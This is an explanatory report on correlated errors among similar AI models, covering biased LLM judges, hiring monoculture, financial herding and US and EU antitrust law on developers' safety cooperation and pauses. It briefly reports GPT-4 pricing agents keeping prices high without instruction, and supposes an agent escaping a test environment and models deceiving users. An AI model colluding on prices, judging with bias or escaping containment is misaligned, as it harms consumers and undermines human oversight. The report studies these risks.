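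Kim and colleagues' judges only compared answers, whereas a real judge reads a response and may notice a flaw in it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges read 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions and mark them right or wrong without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to each model using CAPA scores from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge.

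A judge model that favors similar models can reverse a ranking. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Preventing a judge from grading itself, as leaderboards often do, doesn't remove the advantage it gives to similar models.

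### Training a model on another's labels

Similarity also affects how much one model can teach another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from examples labeled by a smaller one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%.

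Students improved more on tasks where their errors differed from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. A plausible explanation is that a supervisor can correct a student's mistake only if the supervisor doesn't make the same one. To look for knowledge that came from the supervisor, the researchers also trained students on the true answers. On the questions these students got wrong but the supervisor got right, students trained by the supervisor were right 42.2% of the time.

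Neither of Goel and colleagues' experiments proves that similarity is the cause. Proving this would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The student models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters.

### What makes agreement informative

The most direct test is to measure how often the models are wrong when they agree on the task. A bank could take 300 payments that its models classified the same way and have an expert check them. If the expert found no errors, the bank could be about 95% confident that the error rate among such payments was below 1%. The result would apply only to similar payments and the same versions of the models. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar check for judges, comparing each judge's assessments with known answers separately for each model, because a judge can score one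 model too high and another too low.

Agreement also means more when the models rely on different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify who was speaking in recordings of city council meetings, giving it the material in three different ways. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method. Three models from different companies that all read the same faulty document could do worse than one model that uses three separate sources.

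Different training data can help for the same reason. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes a rare group of qualified applicants who happen to be missing from a shared set of training data. Every model trained on those data may reject them, and training more models on the same data doesn't help, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the group. Models trained on separate data are less likely to all make this mistake, because each new set may include people from the group.

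When models may share a mistake, an outside check is more useful than another model's answer. For example, running a program can reveal a bug that every model missed. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that needs no answer key. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The check misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent, so someone has to compare the numbers to catch them.

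## What happens when many institutions rely on similar models?

A job applicant can't choose or test the models that different employers use, as the bank in the earlier examples could with its three fraud detectors. If the employers' models make the same mistakes, applying elsewhere may not help. Employers as a group may also hire weaker candidates, even though each has bought a better algorithm.

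Some of these harms are better established than others.

| Possible harm | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Employers hire weaker candidates overall | Modelled; simulations give mixed results |
| Every employer rejects the same applicants | Observed at one vendor of hiring software; simulated with language models |
| Institutions never discover that they misjudged someone | Modelled |
| Investors all sell at once | Predicted from reasoning and earlier crises |
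| Sellers keep prices high without an agreement | Simulated with language models |
| Human forecasters adopt the models' errors | Tested on one website and not detected |

### Two employers and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate's true value is the same to both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

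Suppose there are three candidates, two equally strong and one weak. Every ranking method puts the two strong candidates in random order, so the methods differ only in where they place the weak one.

| Weak candidate's place | Human evaluator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 40% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

The algorithm is more accurate, since a firm hiring alone would choose the weak candidate 10% of the time using the algorithm and 20% of the time using a human evaluator.

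If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. One of them therefore hires the weak candidate whenever that candidate is not ranked last, which happens 50% of the time.

If both firms use human evaluators, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, it hires a strong candidate, and the second firm hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. That is the weak candidate if the second firm's evaluator ranked that person first (20%), or second behind the strong candidate already hired (half of 30%, or 15%). One of the firms therefore hires the weak candidate 20% + 80% × 35% = 48% of the time, slightly less often than with the more accurate method.

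But neither firm has a reason to go back to human evaluators. The next table shows one firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 24% | 25.75% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and face a 25% risk, compared with 24% if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver takes the route that looks fastest.

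A good enough algorithm removes the problem. If it ranked the weak candidate last 60% of the time, two firms sharing it would hire that candidate only 40% of the time, and both would be better off than with human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox can arise whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking errors. In a third case, with 15 candidates,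 the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with a separate one of equal accuracy.

### How large is the employers' loss?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the two firms' hires were worth about 4% less in total when both firms used the algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the algorithm, compared with 0.552 with human evaluators. Employers would struggle to notice such a loss. But the model also allows for bad hires who cost more than they produce, and with such hires Kleinberg and Raghavan could construct cases in which sharing an algorithm turned an overall gain into a loss.

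*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would give. The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (A different Kleinberg, Jon, co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

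The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement in two cases. In the first, at least half of the best arrangement's value comes from candidates whom other firms have already hired under the actual choices. Those candidates are hired either way, so the actual total is at least half of the best. In the second, more than half of the value comes from candidates who would still be available to the firms that hire them in the best arrangement. A firm could get someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the ranking it uses in that arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their actual choices must already produce at least that much value.

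Hedden and Raghavan cite a version of this result as evidence that the harm is modest. A guarantee of half is weak, though, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that no better guarantee holds in general. The result also assumes that no candidate has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A systematically prejudiced ranking can violate the second assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for mild violations and show that none exists if the violations can be arbitrarily large.

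Firms may also avoid part of the loss by accounting for their rivals' use of the same ranking. A small employer that knows every rival is pursuing the ten top-ranked candidates can interview the eleventh. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) found that the total benefit can be much higher when firms respond strategically to the algorithm's output instead of following it.

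Kim and colleagues tested the prediction about employers by simulating job markets with real résumés and language models. They used only 30 applicants, whom the researchers had rated themselves. When firms used language models, the best applicants were least likely to find jobs if every firm used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. But firms did best when each used one of the developers' latest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. In this simulation, the newer models' accuracy helped employers more than variety did.

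### When every employer rejects the same person

Systemic exclusion means every institution rejects the same person because they all judge alike. Kim and colleagues simulated it using the models' résumé ratings described earlier. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

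If each firm had instead chosen a quarter of the applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter, and the other 75% would have had none. The mixture of models therefore gave applicants many more chances than a single model would have, but far fewer than 20 independent decisions would have.

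The comparison with random choice exaggerates the harm, however, because choosing at random is not a sensible way to hire. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and 20 careful recruiters working separately would have rejected them too. The simulation shows how often the models rejected the same applicants, but finding out how often they were wrong would require an independent judgement of each applicant.

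Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, came closer to separating prejudice from good judgement. They asked ten openly available models, each from a different developer, to choose between two fictional applicants for a job. They created 760 pairs of applicants across 76 occupations and made eight versions of one applicant in each pair, changing the name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose him or her less than half the time.

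If every model had chosen at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded under this definition. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the finished versions of the same models excluded 17.3%. Part of the increase may be an improvement, because qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in the finished models' choices, compared with 9.3% for the base models. Also, because every comparison between two applicants has a loser, ten perfect recruiters who judged the same pairs would all reject the weaker applicant in each, and half of all applicants would count as excluded.

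The experiment presented the same applicant at different ages. The finished models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants, aged 45 to 58, and 14.5% of the younger ones, aged 22 to 35, a difference that qualifications can't explain. Eight of the ten models were less favourable to older applicants in their finished form than in their base form. If employers used these models, an older applicant who suffered from the bias at one company would probably face it again at the next. The models were fairly small and saw only short profiles, so the figures may not apply to the systems employers buy.

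### Evidence from real job applications

The best evidence that exclusion happens outside simulations comes from pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software to large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the results of the client's employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. These programs were much simpler than language models.

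On average, the programs did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers typically rejected those people. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If rejections had been independent, with a 41.8% chance at each position, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that kept each position's own rejection rate. At every number of applications, they still found more people rejected from all their positions than independence would predict.

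The vendor's methods may explain this. It kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so poor results could count against someone for most of a year. Different companies also shared 42 of the programs, so an applicant rejected by one company was certain to be rejected by another using the same program, though this affected few applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern by reanalysing an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess rejection may be distinctive to algorithms from a single provider.

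That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, and even employers with nothing in common will tend to reject the same weak applicants. The pymetrics data show that one vendor's customers often rejected the same people, but they don't show how much of this the shared vendor caused. A fairer test would follow real applicants to employers that use unrelated methods.

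Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 495 of its programs on a random sample of 939 applicants, and at least 52 programs recommended each applicant. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each applicant to positions that attracted similar people, an applicant had to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

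Combining many employers' results can also hide discrimination from regulators. American regulators look more closely when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, the vendor's programs recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten failed it for Black applicants.

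Similar patterns appear outside hiring. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found evidence in several settings that commercial systems fail the same people, and that improving individual models mostly did not reduce these shared failures. The models also had more trouble with cases that human experts got wrong, but this explained only part of the overlap.

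### How applicants can gain

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that applicants can be better off on average when all employers use the same algorithm. In their model, firms have a fixed number of jobs, too few for all the applicants. Every firm would rank the applicants in the same order if it knew their true values. Applicants' preferences among the firms are random, and all applicants prefer any job to none.

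Suppose 100 people apply to two firms with 25 jobs each, and half of them prefer each firm. If the firms share a ranking, both make offers to the same top 50 people, who all get their first choice. If the firms' judgements are completely unrelated, each firm must make offers to about 29 people to fill the 50 jobs between them. About nine people get two offers and 41 get only one, which often comes from the firm they like less. The firms still hire 50 people, but only about 29 get their first choice.

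Fifty people are left without a job in both cases, so a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. It mainly hurts good applicants whom it misjudges. When firms evaluate applicants separately, at least one is likely to recognise these applicants' ability. Peng and Garg prove that with many such firms, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, provided that very large evaluation errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if such errors are common, separate evaluations approach random selection, because most people who get offers are those whom some firm has greatly overrated.

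A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can apply widely, because each extra application adds little to their chance of being hired. Kim and colleagues simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. Applicants who found work liked their jobs most, on average, when all firms used the same language model. In that case, applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find work, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

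These results don't contradict the 20% who got no interview, because that simulation counted interviews and this one counts jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argue for counting jobs, since an interview that doesn't lead to a job is usually worth little. That seems right when the number of jobs is fixed. It is less convincing for loans, because banks can lend less in total if their models rate more borrowers as risky, although Hedden and Raghavan think lending is roughly similar to hiring. Peng and Garg acknowledge that their results don't address the danger of one algorithm spreading racial or social prejudice through a whole market.

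A fixed total could also hide the worse problem of the same people being left out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this would happen, because any decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work. They also show that a group of different algorithms can keep excluding the same person. The pymetrics records give some reason for concern, though, because that system was designed to keep people's scores unchanged for 330 days.

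### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Hedden and Raghavan consider a different objection perhaps the most compelling. An institution usually learns whether it was right about the people it accepts, but not about those it rejects. Suppose a lender has a few bad experiences with borrowers from a new industry, just by bad luck. If its algorithm then refuses everyone from that industry, the lender will make no further loans that could reveal the mistake. If four lenders learn separately and each has a 20% chance of such bad luck, the chance that all four are misled is 0.16%. If all four rely on one algorithm that faces the same risk, the chance is 20%.

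Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, decision-makers who pool their experience and always pick whichever of two options looks better are more likely to miss the truly better one than separate groups are. They then simulated a job market with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Only one firm could hire each person, so firms had to move down the list. Separate initial judgements still led to better hires than a single judgement of similar quality. But a shared algorithm that pooled all the firms' initial information did better than either, so the single judgement did worse because it started with less information.

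Large online platforms reduce this problem by occasionally trying options that look worse. An employer or bank has less reason to do so, since it would pay for the experiment while its competitors could benefit from what it learned. So far, this harm has appeared only in models, and it would be hard to observe because the missing evidence is about people nobody accepted.

### Selling at the same time

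Similar decisions can do more damage in financial markets, because one firm's sale lowers the value of what the others own. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, each has a 10% chance of selling on a given day, and the price collapses if four or more sell together. If the funds decide independently, the price collapses on about 1.3% of days. If they all follow the same model, it collapses on 10% of days, although an average of one fund sells per day in both cases. The falling price may then lead other investors' models to recommend selling too.

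Each fund may look safe when a regulator examines it alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes the same danger when institutions use the same risk models and their investments appear diversified until they fail together. The mechanism does not depend on the kind of model. The credit ratings that failed before the 2008 crisis, for example, did not involve language models.

Financial authorities now apply this argument to AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, warned in 2024 that widespread use of common AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and so worsen a crisis. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that firms using similar models could take similar positions and react the same way under stress. These are predictions, not findings about a crisis AI has caused. Whether they come true depends partly on how much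 freedom firms give their models, since two banks with the same forecast can have different limits on what they may sell.

Several models can also share a security weakness, so an attacker who finds it in one may be able to use it against the others.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Sellers that use language models to set prices might avoid competing even if nobody tells them to. Suppose two petrol stations each buy petrol at $1 a litre and evenly split sales of 100 litres a day. If both charge $1.50, each earns $25 a day. A station that cuts its price to $1.45 wins all the customers and earns $45 that day. But if its rival retaliates the next day and both charge $1.05 from then on, each earns only $2.50 a day. Over 30 days, the station that cut its price first earns $117.50, compared with $750 if it had left its price alone. Each station can work this out for itself and keep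 its price high without contacting the other.

In 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They did not instruct the agents to collude, but prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above that level prices settled, and the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Because the customers were also simulated, the experiment shows that language models can behave this way, but not how often this has raised prices in real shops.

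Economists call this tacit coordination. Here it occurs among the users of AI models and doesn't require any agreement among the developers. Two petrol stations could keep their prices high using models from OpenAI and Anthropic while those companies compete for the stations' business. The developers could also agree on prices for their models while the stations keep undercutting each other. An investigator who finds high prices in one market therefore can't infer collusion in the other.

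Similar models might make tacit coordination easier, since a seller could predict a rival's response by asking its own model what it would do in the rival's position. Testing this conjecture would require comparing sellers that use the same model with sellers whose models respond differently.

### Do people adopt the models' errors?

Shared errors would do more harm if the models' users adopted them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, the website whose questions it had put to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, it compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

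The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But as events unfold, human forecasts tend to move towards the true outcome, and the models' predictions were often near it too. To separate the two influences, the study fitted the equation

change = b₀ + b₁(outcome − old forecast) + b₂(model's forecast − old forecast)

where b₂ measures any movement towards the models beyond the movement towards the truth. The estimate was 0.023, which means that if the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the old human one, the community moved up by an extra 0.23 points. This was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the extra movement could plausibly have been as much as 0.7 points.

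The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, because their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161). People with less experience might rely on a model more.

The timing is a more serious weakness. The study generated its model forecasts in 2025, and GPT-4o did not exist in February 2023. The study therefore tested whether people had moved towards the predictions of models they could not yet have used. This test would detect an influence only if the earlier ChatGPT made similar forecasts and people had started using it within three months of its release.

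The study's comparison of errors by topic shows no sign of people copying the models either. People's errors became less like the models' after ChatGPT's launch, though that change could easily be due to chance. It would be much more informative to randomly give some forecasters access to a model and check whether their errors became more like the model's and more like one another's.

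## When does cooperation on safety weaken competition?

AI developers' agreements on safety can weaken competition. Unlike the petrol stations in the earlier example, which kept their prices high without speaking to each other, these developers talk directly. Their agreements can add costs that small companies can't afford, shut out a rival's design, reveal companies' plans to their competitors, or limit what the companies make and how fast they improve it. American courts usually accept safety standards that competitors write together, but they are much more hostile to agreements to produce less. A pact to slow down AI development might count as such an agreement.

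### How the harm arises

A safety rule often costs a large company and a small one about the same. Suppose the rule requires a certificate that costs $20 million a year, and subscribers pay $240 a year for a chatbot. For a company with 50 million subscribers, the certificate costs 40 cents per subscriber, or about 0.2% of revenue. For a start-up with 500,000 subscribers, it costs $40 per subscriber, or about 17% of revenue. The large company may even profit from the rule. If competition from the start-up would have forced the large company to cut its annual price by 50 cents, keeping the start-up out is worth $25 million a year, more than the certificate costs.

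Hassabis proposes exempting less capable models, which would spare most small developers this expense. But a developer would face the whole cost at once when its models crossed the capability threshold, just as it was becoming good enough to challenge the leaders.

A standard can also exclude a way of releasing models. Suppose the leading developers agree that a company must be able to withdraw any model it later finds dangerous. No company can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the rule would shut out every developer that releases its models for download. The rule might still be good, because a downloadable model with a dangerous capability stays available indefinitely. But it would also remove competitors of the companies that wrote it, and no one could tell from its wording which effect they wanted.

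Information about a rival's plans can weaken competition even if nobody promises anything. Suppose a developer intends to release a model in March because it expects a rival's in April. At a safety meeting, it learns that the rival's model has failed a test and won't be ready until September. It can now wait too, leaving customers with the older model for six more months. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns against sharing release dates and pricing plans, and notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer sensitive information from it. But limiting that access conflicts with safety, because testing a model before release can prevent harm that later testing can only discover. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic,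 when they tested each other's models in 2025, tested only those already released.

Cooperation weakens competition most directly when developers agree to produce less or improve their models more slowly. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion a year, and each can spend $1 billion on a better model. If only one spends it, that developer wins 70% of the market. The table shows one developer's profit, ignoring other costs.

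| | Rival improves its model | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company improves its model | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Company does not | $3 billion | $5 billion |

Suppose two companies each earn more by improving their models, whatever the other does, so both improve and earn $4 billion. If they agreed not to, each would earn $5 billion and customers would lose the better models. As in the race to the bottom on safety, each would prefer joint restraint but won't hold back alone. A company's willingness to slow down with its rivals is weak evidence that slowing down is good for the public, because the company might profit even if it isn't. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) argues that competitors can't be trusted to choose the best rate of innovation because they would choose the most profitable one, which would almost certainly be much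 lower.

### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains the people who sign it, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must first show that the companies made an agreement. A developer that slows down by itself doesn't violate section 1, even if it hopes that others will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint can't rest only on companies behaving alike and must also allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. The petrol stations would therefore probably not be liable under section 1.

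The court then decides how closely to examine the agreement. Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, so the court condemns them without hearing the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm, and the companies may then show a benefit. The plaintiff can reply that a less harmful agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

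The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect treble damages, or three times their loss. Even a developer with the federal government's approval may therefore face an expensive lawsuit.

About 600 private standard-setting organisations operate in the United States, according to Hovenkamp. Competitors often run these bodies, which write common technical rules for an industry. In the 1960s the Supreme Court treated private safety standards with extreme suspicion and came close to a per se rule against them. Courts now apply the rule of reason unless the standard is a cover for a cartel, and they nearly always approve a reasonable process. A good standard lets manufacturers know in advance what to build, and lets customers and governments compare products.

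In the leading example, *Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980), a maker of commercial refrigerators sued a private testing body that had rejected its design, and a federal appeals court sided with the testing body. The court wrote that to win, a manufacturer must show either that the body discriminated between it and its competitors or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". This standard gives developers considerable freedom to write a common AI test. It also means that antitrust law offers little protection when a reasonable test misses the same fault in every developer's product, because the test doesn't discriminate against any of them.

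Companies can use a standards body to block a rival's product, as happened in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. A company that made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, asked the association to approve it. Producers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel producers argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the association was a private body whose members included people with an economic interest in the result. An AI developer may ask Congress for a rule that hurts its rivals, but it risks antitrust liability if it fills a private standards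 committee with its own supporters to get one.

Hydrolevel, the plaintiff in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor sat on the engineering society's boiler committee and helped draft an inquiry about such devices. The committee's chairman replied with a letter suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and the competitor's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the people responsible had acted in its name. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would run the same risk if a developer's employee issued a misleading opinion on a rival's model.

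The case that most threatens a slowdown is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The refrigerator testers and the engineers both claimed to protect the public. The testers gave customers information about a product and left manufacturers to compete to meet the standard, while the engineers' rule could protect safety only by preventing competition. Under the rule of reason, a court can count better information or a better product as a benefit to competition, but it can't easily accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

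### European law

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict or distort competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must also be indispensable to those aims, and it must not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. In a 2023 regulation on joint research, the European Commission wrote that cooperation is most likely to promote progress if the companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities".

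In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies under EU law and concluded that careful design should avoid serious problems. Companies can keep an agreement outside the ban on anticompetitive agreements or design it to meet the conditions for exemption. A shared safety test could meet those conditions fairly easily. An agreement to slow development would be harder to defend because it delays technical progress, though the companies could argue that consumers benefit from avoiding a disaster.

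A company that breaks EU competition rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and private claims can cost it more than the fine. The rules also apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU, so American developers with customers there would still have to comply even if Congress exempted them from the Sherman Act.

### Incident reports, release tests and slowdowns

The legal risk of cooperation on AI safety depends mostly on what the companies agree to do.

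| Cooperation | Likely treatment in the United States | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Including prices, customers or release dates |
| A common release test | Rule of reason; usually lawful | Rejecting a rival's model without good reason |
| An agreed slowdown | Possibly illegal per se | Binding promises between competitors |

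Incident reports are the easiest case. Suppose an agent escapes from a closed test environment through a faulty software tool, and its developer warns other companies. Those companies need to know which tool failed and how, but not when the developer plans to sell the agent or at what price. Felstead (2025) thinks most cooperation of this kind is unlikely to raise serious concerns and would probably survive antitrust review under the rule of reason.

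Two existing statutes may also help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A report of an AI agent breaking into another company's computers might qualify, but a report of a model deceiving its users probably wouldn't. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models.

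A common release test requires more care. A standards body that covers a whole industry usually has enough market power to harm competition, so the outcome of a legal challenge depends on how the body behaves. Hovenkamp notes that members may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. A start-up whose model failed the test would probably lose a lawsuit if every developer took the same test and the test measured a real danger. It would have a much stronger case if a leading company's model had passed with the same score, or if competitors' employees had chosen the pass mark after seeing the start-up's results.

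The test must also concern the product. A 30-day review delays each release slightly so that someone can check the model. A rule that no company may release more than one model a year, however safe the models are, limits output directly and would carry far more legal risk.

An agreed slowdown is the hardest case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) responds to an essay in which the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The paper analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, which has four versions. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops working on it, and other developers stop working on similar models. The developers investigate, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

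| Version | Why the other developers stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | They promised one another that they would | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each promised the same auditor that it would | More defensible, but still a coordinated limit |
| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | None for complying with the law |

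Among the kinds of pause that need no new law, the one with the least legal risk is also the least likely to work, because a developer that stops voluntarily can't be sure its rivals will stop too. A credible pause needs firm promises, notice of failed tests, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. As Felstead points out, these features also prove that the companies made an agreement and show its terms.

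Developers would have some arguments against applying the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to American college football because teams must agree on some restrictions to have a sport at all. A developer might argue that nobody can sell advanced AI safely without similar cooperation, but the comparison is strained because AI companies already sell their products without such an agreement. Felstead argues more persuasively that a court might treat a monitored pause more generously because the harm from a catastrophic failure would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Hovenkamp also allows that a powerful enough threat might overcome the courts' resistance, though he thinks a private agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work.

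A rule that each developer must hold back its own failed model resembles an ordinary product standard. A rule that stops one company's work because another company's model failed is harder to justify. Evidence that rival models share faults would help justify it, since a dangerous failure in one model would then suggest that the others could fail in the same way. But a plaintiff could reply that requiring the other developers to test their own models for the same fault would restrict competition less than stopping work on all of them.

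### The dispute of 2026

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, are linked with the effort. The exemption had not become law by mid-September.

The issue became prominent on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't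 need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work.

The government's response was mostly hostile. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "They're asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He didn't name Anthropic, and he said he was giving a personal opinion, so his remarks don't commit the FTC to a position. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

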